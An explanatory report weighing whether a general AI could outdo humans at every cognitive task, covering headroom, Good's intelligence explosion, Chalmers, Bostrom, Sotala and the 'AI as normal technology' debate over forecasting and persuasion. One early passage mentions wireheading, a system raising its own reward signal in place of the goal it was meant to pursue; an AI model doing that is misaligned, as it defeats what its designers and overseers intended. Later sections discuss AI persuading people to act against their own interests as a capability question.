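# Could a general AI do everything humans can do, and do it better?

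## The question and what "better" and "best possible" can mean

This report asks whether a general AI could do everything people can do, and do it better. A general AI is a system able to take on any cognitive task a person can, as opposed to one built for a single task such as chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. The idea predates the term; in the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. By September 2026, well-known computer scientists had signed a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, as CBS News reported in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence*.

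The argument for yes starts from the limits on human brains, which had to use little energy and fit inside a skull that could pass through birth. Computers face neither limit. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adds that there is no known reason to think brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. It also concedes that the group had seen no careful task-by-task estimate of how much room for improvement is left.

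Critics raise two objections to this argument. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that trained people are already close to the limit on some of the most important tasks, such as forecasting elections. The other objection is that the argument covers too much, because if every ability has room to grow, so do the harmful and self-defeating ones, including wireheading, in which a system raises its own reward signal directly instead of achieving what its designers meant the signal to measure.

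All of these positions depend on what "better" means, whom the AI has to beat, and where the limit lies.

### Senses of "better"

The most familiar sense of "better" is higher quality, such as a stronger move or a more accurate diagnosis. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for comparing AI systems with people across ten mental faculties. They treat response speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want evaluators to measure it everywhere. A self-driving car that identifies a hazard correctly but too late has failed, and a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours to do the same. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes his distinction between a "speed superintelligence", which does what a human does but faster,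 and a "quality superintelligence", which can carry out intellectual tasks people cannot manage in practice. Bostrom also described a collective form, made of many smaller minds working together.

If "better" means cheaper, a verdict goes out of date sooner than it does under any other meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need roughly $1,000 in ten years. If the trend holds, a system that costs more than people do today can become cheaper than them without getting any better at the task.

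A program can be better than people on average and still be unreliable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained only to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. They beat KataGo, although they played so badly otherwise that amateurs could beat them. Human experts then learned to use the same trick against several superhuman programs. KataGo was better than any person on average but worse than a competent amateur in the positions that the trick produced. That gap may have narrowed. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, said in July 2026 that clever moves could lure a Go program into mistakes ten years ago but that a player now has to meet it with skill, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*. This is one expert's impression from ordinary play, and it is weak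 evidence of what a deliberate search for weaknesses would find.

Finally, breadth is how many tasks a system does well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a scale that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, which rates performance and generality separately. On this scale, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a "virtuoso" in performance but narrow in generality.

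### Better than whom?

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that "superhuman" can mean better than the average person, the average expert, every individual human, or all of humanity working together. Writers use nearly the whole range. Genewein and colleagues reserve "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual technical name for general AI, for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the level of a well-educated adult. The DeepMind scale runs from the 50th percentile of skilled adults, through the 90th and 99th, to above all humans.

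The standard of the best human is hard to apply. Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and find where the AI falls among them. They regard matching the top scorer as a somewhat stronger test than reaching the 99th percentile, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. No practical sample captures everything people can do, so a system could beat everyone in the sample on every faculty and still lose to a specialist outside it.

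Video games give a clear case of a verdict that depends on the standard. Researchers used to score game-playing programs on a scale where 0% was the result of a player acting at random and 100% was the result of one human baseline. On that scale Rainbow, a program from 2017, had a median score of about 200% across a set of Atari games, which looks comfortably superhuman. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on the same scale. Their median was about 4,400%. The program that doubled the score of a beginner was nowhere near the best people, and nothing about the program had changed. (A world record is itself a severe standard, since it is the best single run by anyone over many years, and even the record holder usually falls short of it.)

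Comparing AI with teams of people raises the bar further. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to do the work in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010. With unlimited tools, people could first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem, so nothing could ever count as better than people.

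Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view of tools. They think tool use is what makes human intelligence special, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. If people may use the system they are competing against, this is nearly true by definition, because they can always hand the task over to it. It is still an open question whether the people add anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. A fair contest needs a stated rule about tools, and Burnell and colleagues adopt the rule that both sides get the same instructions and the same external tools.

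### Three meanings of "best possible"

The optimum on a task is the best result any agent could reach, given stated information and resources. With no limit on computation, theorists can define it exactly. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent π by its expected reward V in every computable environment μ, counting simpler environments more heavily:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ

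Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable world as a hypothesis and gives more weight to the simple ones. After each observation it updates those weights by Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is best on average, and that a specialised agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is also incomputable. Real programs can approach it from below but never run it, so it sets an upper limit without showing how close they can get.

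A more practical notion takes the machine as given. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long to do so. Such a program is perfect in principle and useless at the board. They ask instead for the best program that a given machine can run:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

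where E is the environment and V measures how well the program does there, delays included. This is the resource-limited optimum, and it moves whenever the machine changes. A grandmaster might play close to the best chess that a brain can produce in three minutes and still be far below the best that a data centre can produce in the same three minutes. Someone who says that people are "near the optimum" therefore has to say whose resources they have in mind.

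The remaining kind of limit is a ceiling on value. Some tasks offer limited value, and people already get most of it. AI Impacts mentions choosing lunch from a menu. Even a far more intelligent mind can only pick one of the dishes, and the best choice is seldom much better than the one a person makes.

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the optimum, and each kind of optimum gives its own figure. It is easy to confuse with the size of people's mistakes. Suppose that, on all the information available, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Forecasters are often graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), where lower is better. For a true chance p and a forecast q, the expected score is

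p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A perfect forecaster gives q = 0.7 and still has an expected score of 0.21. This is the irreducible error, which no forecaster could remove with the information available. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, of which only 0.01 is headroom.

The critics reason in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute irreducible error to randomness in the events themselves, which no amount of intelligence can remove. But this argument is vulnerable because some of what looks like randomness is missing information. If new polling moved the candidate's chance to 95%, for example, the irreducible error would drop to about 0.05. A system that finds or combines evidence that people overlook would likewise reduce error below what had seemed to be the minimum.

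### Tic-tac-toe, phone numbers and Go

An AI cannot literally be better than people at everything, because people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and a child can learn a strategy that never loses. An AI might set more traps for a careless opponent, but it cannot beat a person who knows the strategy. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) avoids this problem by defining a superhuman AI as one that outperforms people in some games and is never outperformed by them in any.

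The value of taking down a phone number reaches its maximum once the digits are right. If a clerk gets 99 numbers in 100 right, a flawless machine would get only one more right in every 100. AI Impacts notes that there is still room to do even tasks like this substantially faster or more cheaply than a person does. Software can copy a million numbers from a file in the time the clerk needs for a few. But when a caller reads the number aloud, the caller sets the pace, and most of the speed advantage disappears.

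The headroom in Go is large, and a match in July 2026 gives some idea of how large. Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that he chose the handicap because people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He resigned the first game about 29 points behind, a swing of about 47 points, then won the next two to take the series 2–1. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he began the deciding game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and won by 11.5, so KataGo made up 7 points even in his most convincing win.

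So the best human, after months of preparation against programs of this kind, was about two stones weaker than the best machine. Three games are a small sample, and Shin said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms. The handicap may also understate the difference, since by his account the program takes no desperate risks when it is behind. KataGo does not play perfectly either. The tricks that beat it in 2022 exposed errors in its play, and nobody knows how many stones a perfect player could give it. The best possible play is therefore at least as far above Shin's as KataGo's is. Human players have also improved. The commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, a human would have struggled even with three stones.

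### Possible, buildable, and all in one system

Headroom shows only that better performance is possible, not that anyone could build an AI that achieves it. AI Impacts illustrates the difference with Niagara Falls. It is physically possible for every drop to fall exactly as it did over the last ten minutes, because that just happened, but perhaps no one will ever be able to reproduce it deliberately. The page argues that the obstacles to doing so, an unmanageable description and unattainable precision, do not seem to apply to minds. Current AI systems support this point, since they already do many of the things brains do. Still, the argument rests on the absence of known obstacles, so it is weaker than a demonstration, such as the one that exists for Go.

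The claim that one system could do this on every task is stronger still, and human brains do not show that it is possible even at human level. No single person matches the best surgeon, the best translator and the best physicist. AI Impacts observes that if a brain could hold only enough knowledge for one career, a machine able to do any career would have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost more to run. Humanity as a whole performs every task at the level of the best human, but it does so by dividing the work. For the same reason, the page defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some. That is a much weaker standard than one machine that is better at everything, though the size of the gap depends on what counts as one machine. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to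 consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and some of those could be copies retrained as specialists.

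## The argument that human abilities fall short of the best possible

The idea that machines would outdo people at thinking is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The best-known version is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though other writers usually date it to 1965), which begins by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

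Good's machine, by definition, outdoes people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The explosion requires superiority only at designing machines, so a machine that had this ability but was poor at law or poetry would also start one.

In the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good says that machines are faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but that people are more imaginative. He expected computer pulses to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought the machine would have to do a great many things in parallel. He also thought that someone would probably build it within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the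 date.

### Chalmers's three steps

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turns Good's sketch into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI (equivalence), that AI will lead to AI+ (extension), and that AI+ will lead to AI++ (amplification), unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

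Chalmers gives two reasons to accept equivalence. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

To argue that AI can exceed human limits, Chalmers claims that developers will probably reach AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible. Neither is brain simulation, because past a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms usually are extendible, since programmers nearly always find ways to improve them. The case for going beyond human level therefore rests on these methods rather than on brain simulation, which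 gives a clear reason to think that human-level AI is possible but little reason to expect anything better. Chalmers replies that simulated brains on fast hardware would help researchers find an extendible method.

An opponent of this step could argue that people are already as intelligent as any system could be, that no easy path leads from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, or that people can build minds as intelligent as their own but no more so. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible. He writes that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound, and that designers can jump to a distant design, whereas evolution has to move in small steps.

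Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can produce a proportionately more intelligent successor. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations would bring a hundredfold increase. Chalmers also considers that the gains might shrink, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above its starting point. The machines would still be more intelligent than the people who started the series, so diminishing returns are a much stronger objection to superintelligence than to the claim that people can be surpassed.

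Prinz (2013) objects that, by the argument's own induction, the explosion should already have happened. But Chalmers starts the induction with the first machine that is more intelligent than its maker. Until now people have made new minds by having children, which is not an extendible method.

### Bostrom's list and the AI Impacts premises

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives more reasons to expect machines to surpass brains. AI Impacts quotes a summary of them by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer's clock ticks about two billion times, roughly ten million times as often. Signals travel along nerves at hundreds of metres a second and through optical links at the speed of light, about a million times as fast. Computers can also be much larger than brains, which have to fit in a skull, and some supercomputers fill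 a warehouse. Machines need not tire after a few hours or decay over decades, and engineers can edit and copy them far more easily than brains.

The speed ratios compare components, and a processor does very little in one clock cycle, so the ratios do not show that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. The advantage in copying does not depend on these ratios. Once one copy of a program has learned to read X-rays, every other copy can have the skill the same day, whereas each human radiologist trains for years.

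AI Impacts builds these advantages into an argument whose central part has four steps:

1. Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. There is no known reason to expect that brains are near the limits of possible intelligence.
3. Machines have some intrinsic advantages, partly because they escape constraints that shaped the brain.
4. Superhuman AI is therefore very likely to be physically possible.

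Six more steps lead from there to the conclusion that someone will probably build superhuman AI, mainly because it would be profitable. AI Impacts estimates that its economic value would be at least on the scale of the global labour market, and expects its creators to capture a substantial part of that. It calls this step relatively uncertain, because social or legal penalties could cancel the profit.

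The argument from human brains relies on what humanity as a whole can do. Humanity is expensive to run, so the argument needs a rule for counting cost. AI Impacts counts only the labour of the person who does each task. That seems fair, since everyone else is busy with other tasks, but it means that human brains prove nothing about what a single cheap machine could do.

The claim that nothing places brains near the limit is only a claim that evidence is missing. It is persuasive because of an argument about coincidence, which Chalmers makes in his remark about evolution. How capable brains became depended partly on skull size, energy and the speed of nerves, while how well anyone could possibly do a task depends on the nature of the task. If separate causes set these two levels, it would be odd to find them equal.

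AI Impacts concedes that people play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The coincidence argument fails here because people kept improving at the game until they could get no better. The same could be true of any skill that people have practised to its limit. The argument works only where something other than the task itself stopped human progress, and finding those cases requires looking at the tasks.

### Sotala's two components of expertise

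In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala looks instead at the abilities that tasks require. He treats capability as a kind of prediction, in which an agent learns from a small amount of data which actions will best further its goals. He divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation, and asks how much better than people a machine could be at each.

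One of his examples of pattern recognition comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later, the floor collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about. The lieutenant had unconsciously compared the scene with his stored pattern of a kitchen fire. When no stored pattern fits, experts turn to mental simulation, as when a firefighter imagines attaching a rescue harness in different places to see which would injure the wearer.

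Sotala thinks mental simulation could be improved a lot. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually hold about three causal factors and six steps, while computer models can contain tens of thousands of variables. An AI could also research many parts of a question at once and combine the results, whereas a human forecaster who pursues one part risks losing track of the whole. Sotala cautions that giving a simulated brain more computer memory would not enlarge its working memory, because the human limit may reflect how well the brain separates relevant information from irrelevant. A larger simulation would therefore require better algorithms as well as more hardware.

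More variables do not always help. Klein describes a professor who used only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict, fairly accurately, how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. His main error was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. It did not, so unemployment rose more slowly than he forecast. Sotala takes this as a sign that one extra variable can improve a forecast considerably. The example also suggests that much of the skill is knowing which variable to add.

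For pattern recognition, Sotala cites software that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. He also argues that whether a subject is predictable depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, and a more capable observer might similarly be able to predict other things that people cannot predict today.

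Feedback limits both components. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of experts who perform well, such as weather forecasters, accountants and livestock judges, and experts who perform badly, such as parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out. A machine doing the analysts' job would lack the same feedback, so their poor performance does not by itself mean that a machine could do much better. Sotala replies that an AI could get much of its feedback from existing records, including the vast amount of social interaction preserved online. He accepts that fields such as physics would probably still need new experiments.

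He also checks whether extra intelligence stops helping near the top of the human range. A 50-year study followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. Of the most able quarter, 32% earned doctorates and 3% won tenure at one of the top 50 American universities, compared with 20% and 0.4% of the least able quarter. Careers also depend on schooling and ambition, and a trend within the human range cannot show how far it continues beyond that range. But the figures do not flatten near the top, as they should if extra intelligence stopped helping at about the level of the cleverest people.

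### Lawrence's objection about prediction

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted in an early draft of the paper, Sotala (2016), argues that the world itself limits how much intelligence can achieve. In his view, small errors in a model accumulate the further ahead it is used to predict, until the forecast is too uncertain to be useful, and reducing that uncertainty takes exponentially more computation. Lawrence compares intelligence to precision in machining, which engineers can improve but never make infinite.

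A simple model shows how severe the limit can be. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with error ε stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable maximum E, after a time of

T = d · log₂(E/ε)

Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. A forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely can predict only about twenty days further ahead, because an error grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings. In a system like this, even an enormous advantage in data and computing would add little foresight.

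Sotala accepts that the limits are real but denies that people are necessarily close to them. He cites the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably did not weigh vastly more factors than everyone else. This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit, but much weaker evidence that anything could outperform the best humans, because the tournaments compared people only with other people.

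His other reply is that an agent can succeed without seeing far ahead. In most games, an expert cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move, but responds to each new position better than a novice. The same may be true of rare shocks. Superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee events like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner maintain that superforecasters could forecast what followed, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Lawrence's argument is therefore strong against a machine that plans decades ahead in detail, but weaker against one that keeps revising its plans.

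The draft claimed that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do. The revised paper concludes only that AI could substantially outperform people in many domains. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, but it does not cover everything humans can do.

### From some tasks to every task

The arguments so far support the claim that many tasks have headroom. For an AI to be better at everything, all of them would need it, and tic-tac-toe has none. Other exceptions may come from subjects in which nothing reliable connects the available evidence with the outcome. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts and the future prices of individual stocks in this group. If they are right, a superintelligence would have nothing to learn from there. (Sotala's point about weather forecasting is a reason to doubt that all such subjects will stay unpredictable.)

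No additional premise can show that an AI would do better at tasks humans already do as well as possible. The conclusion has to change to "at least as good at everything, and better wherever there is room for improvement". It could also count speed and cost as ways of being better, which would remove most of the exceptions.

For the remaining tasks, where people fall short of the best possible performance, the argument still needs a reason to think that machines would exceed people on each one. Bostrom's list offers a possible reason, because speed and copying are not tied to any particular task. A machine that equals the best person at a task and runs ten times faster is better at that task whenever time matters. But this reasoning only works for a machine that already matches the best person at every task. Chalmers's equivalence step doesn't establish that, since his "AI" need only match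 an average person overall. Speed also helps little when the work can't be hurried, as in a five-year clinical trial.

Chalmers also restates his argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. Let G be an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and H some other ability that people care about. In his terms, G "loosely tracks" H if, for every level y of H, there is a level x of G such that any system with G above x has H above y. If G grows without limit and loosely tracks H, then H grows without limit too. G cannot loosely track an ability with a ceiling, because no level of G will raise H above its maximum.

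For abilities without a known ceiling, the condition is a factual claim that someone has to establish for each ability. Chalmers calls the extent of these correlations an open question. He finds them more plausible for science than for happiness, and warns that abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines. If the correlations are weak, machines could become vastly better than people at programming but remain worse at settling disputes.

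His fallback is that a machine that is better at programming might also be better at creating systems that are good at H. A machine that is bad at settling disputes might still write a program that is good at it. This extends the argument to many more tasks, but the result is a growing collection of separate systems.

### From many specialists to one general system

Even if for every task there is some machine that beats people, it does not follow that a single machine beats people at every task, just as every lock can have a key without one key opening them all. AI Impacts avoids this problem because its definition requires only a set of systems. An argument for a single general AI needs a further premise about combining those systems.

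The obvious way to combine specialists is to put them all in one system, with a program that chooses one for each task. Suppose the right specialist scores 95 on a task, the best person scores 90, and the wrong specialist scores 40. The combined system beats the person on average only if the program chooses correctly more than about 91% of the time. Even occasional wrong choices can therefore erase a small lead over people, and choosing well across every kind of task is itself a fairly general skill.

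The combined system would also face the storage problem that AI Impacts raises for a machine able to do any career. Shrinking the specialist systems to save memory may stop them from outperforming people.

Some work cannot be divided into separate tasks. A lawyer negotiating a settlement has to remember the documents, judge what the other side will accept and choose the next sentence, all within a few seconds. Three programs might each do one of these things better than any lawyer and still negotiate badly together if they could not use what the others had learned. The argument therefore needs the premise that one system can share information among its skills without making them worse. Without that premise, it still supports the conclusion that separate machines could each outperform the best person at one task, while people keep the work that requires several of those skills at once.

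## The view that people with tools are already near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the argument for headroom is wrong to compare machines with brains. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that what people can do has depended far more on tools than on biology, and that trained people already perform some important tasks about as well as anyone could. They present the essay as a worldview and as their picture of the median outcome, without claiming certainty. Their case does not depend on AI progress stalling, since they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

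### Tools rather than brains

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on whether AI can become more intelligent than people. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern people are, in a sense, already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

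This history shows that people's abilities can grow enormously while their brains stay the same. The brain still matters, though, because using tools takes a certain kind of brain. Giving a chimpanzee a laptop doesn't make it any better at forecasting elections. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, adds that people used their intelligence to develop technology. An AI that was better than people at inventing and using tools would have the same kind of advantage over them that they have over chimpanzees.

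### Speed and the example of chess

Narayanan and Kapoor single out speed as the human weakness. They think it explains why machines win so easily at chess, where a player has to work through a huge number of possible moves in a limited time. In their view, few real tasks need fast calculation or fast reactions. When a task does need speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole system.

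Games are also unusually easy to learn from. AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, became better at chess than any human in only a few hours, starting with little more than a description of the rules, and its mistakes harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same obstacle wherever progress depends on experiments with people, such as in drug testing and economic policy.

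*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's driving example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group concludes that self-driving cars took two decades because their software learned little from each hour of driving, and that future AI may learn more. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already had sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, but it does show that the delay was partly due to how the software learned and not only to the difficulty of driving. Drug trials are a stronger example for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a patient's body takes time to respond however well the researchers reason.

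Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of chess also depends on what "speed" means. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites proving theorems and predicting the structure of proteins as machine successes that have nothing to do with speed. Accuracy in predicting protein structure had levelled off at about 40% before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%. The experts who achieved 40% were already using computers, so people with ordinary tools were far from the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AlphaFold succeeded through a vast amount of computation, which is speed in another form. But if speed includes the amount of computation, it determines success in many more real tasks than they suggest. If it means only quick calculation against the clock and quick reactions, then people fell far short in predicting protein structure for some other reason. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for "relatively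 few" tasks in which AI goes far beyond people, so a handful of examples cannot refute them.

### The two predictions

In many of the other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the remaining error is irreducible and that human performance is essentially near the limit. They name two such areas and make a prediction about each:

- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They have in mind particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
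- AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The second prediction is narrow enough that it would still hold if an AI were better than any campaigner at changing people's opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier tests of persuasion for asking too little of participants. In some tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim at the end of a conversation, which required no sacrifice. In others, they were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway. Neither kind of test shows whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

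Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. If she calls those events 90% likely instead, her Brier score worsens by (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 on average. A simple tool could remove most of this error by changing her 90% forecasts to 80%. An AI that beat her by only this much, or that won an argument only because it kept going all night, might not count against the predictions.

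They also don't say how large a "meaningful" lead is, or when the predictions should be judged. A large and lasting AI lead over the best human teams would refute the first prediction, but a single year without one would not confirm it. AI systems have probably already drawn level with superforecasters on one ongoing test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes in *Not So Fast* that the test covers the novel geopolitical questions its clients ask.

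### Does a limit on prediction put people near it?

The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think that the limit lies at the human level. It doubts that there is a single human level at all. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. To treat the current champion as the limit, the group argues, is like learning that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster. (The analogy is stronger than the case it supports. Anyone can see that a horse is faster than a runner, but nobody has yet met a forecaster who is far better than the best teams.)

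The history of forecasting is better evidence against this view. The AI Futures Project suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters by 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without special tools by 2020. Better performers or better methods surpassed each of these. The group still concedes that forecasting is a good example for its opponents to choose, since it is more plausible that people are near the maximum there than in energy generation, for example.

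In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published five months after their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had helped write the AI Futures Project's response. They say that he mistook their view for a claim about biology. They hold that the irreducible error in forecasting can change over time. Better polling lowers it, training helps people use the additional data, and AI-assisted research might improve that training. But they deny that forecasting resembles chess, in which a great deal of computation gives a decisive advantage. They think forecasting's computational structure is relatively simple, so a well-trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the data.

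This reply works for improvements that came from new data, but some of the progress came from new methods. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, found ways to weight its users' predictions so that the combined forecast was more accurate than individual ones. The weighting needed no new polls, only predictions that people had already made. A statistician in 1980 could have averaged pundits' forecasts by hand. So at several points in the past, skilled people with the tools of their day failed to use information they already had. Each new method may have improved forecasts less than the last, and little may remain to be found, but earlier forecasters could have said the same about their own methods.

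Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, discusses some direct evidence for a nearby limit. In a 2010 study, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office receipts. If crowds of bettors with money at stake can hardly improve on a formula, there may be little left to predict.

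Alexander replies that sport is a misleading guide because leagues try to keep results uncertain. They use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, because few people would watch a game with an obvious winner. Nobody arranges world politics this way, and some geopolitical questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, are easy. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from guessing 50% every time. On Metaculus, where the questions were mostly geopolitical, professional forecasters beat a comparable baseline by 0.13. The limit in sport therefore doesn't apply to geopolitics. However, the larger gain may only reflect easier questions, so it doesn't measure how much error the professionals could still remove.

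Alexander considers it beyond dispute that the best possible forecasting is at least slightly better than the best human forecasting, because even the best forecaster has bad days. He is equally sure that it is less than perfect, because some questions could depend on quantum events nobody can predict. The disagreement is about how much better than the best human forecasting it could be. He puts the chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the top humans at about 70%.

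Persuasion has a different kind of limit because it depends partly on the listener. Someone determined to keep her savings may refuse to hand them over, whatever the argument. The AI Futures Project replies that a person who had never left a small village could not have predicted speakers as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. This is a good reason not to rely on one's own experience of how persuasive people can be, but it is weaker evidence about persuading people to harm themselves, which is what the prediction covers.

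### People with AI as the standard

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI. People have always extended their abilities with tools, and we judge an astronomer by what she can do with a telescope. The comparison matters to Narayanan and Kapoor because of its consequences for safety. They argue that if AI systems are not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, controlling those systems is a much more manageable problem.

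*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this standard rises whenever AI improves. Suppose an AI diagnoses 92 patients in 100 correctly, and a doctor who uses it also gets 92 right because she accepts all its answers. A new version gets 97 right, and so does she. The "human" standard has risen by five points, although the doctor has learned nothing. Her own contribution, the pair's score minus the AI's score alone, was zero both times.

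Chess shows how such a contribution can disappear. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. From 1998 until at least 2017, he maintained that such teams beat the strongest computers. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this outcome for chess, so their standard depends on other tasks turning out differently.

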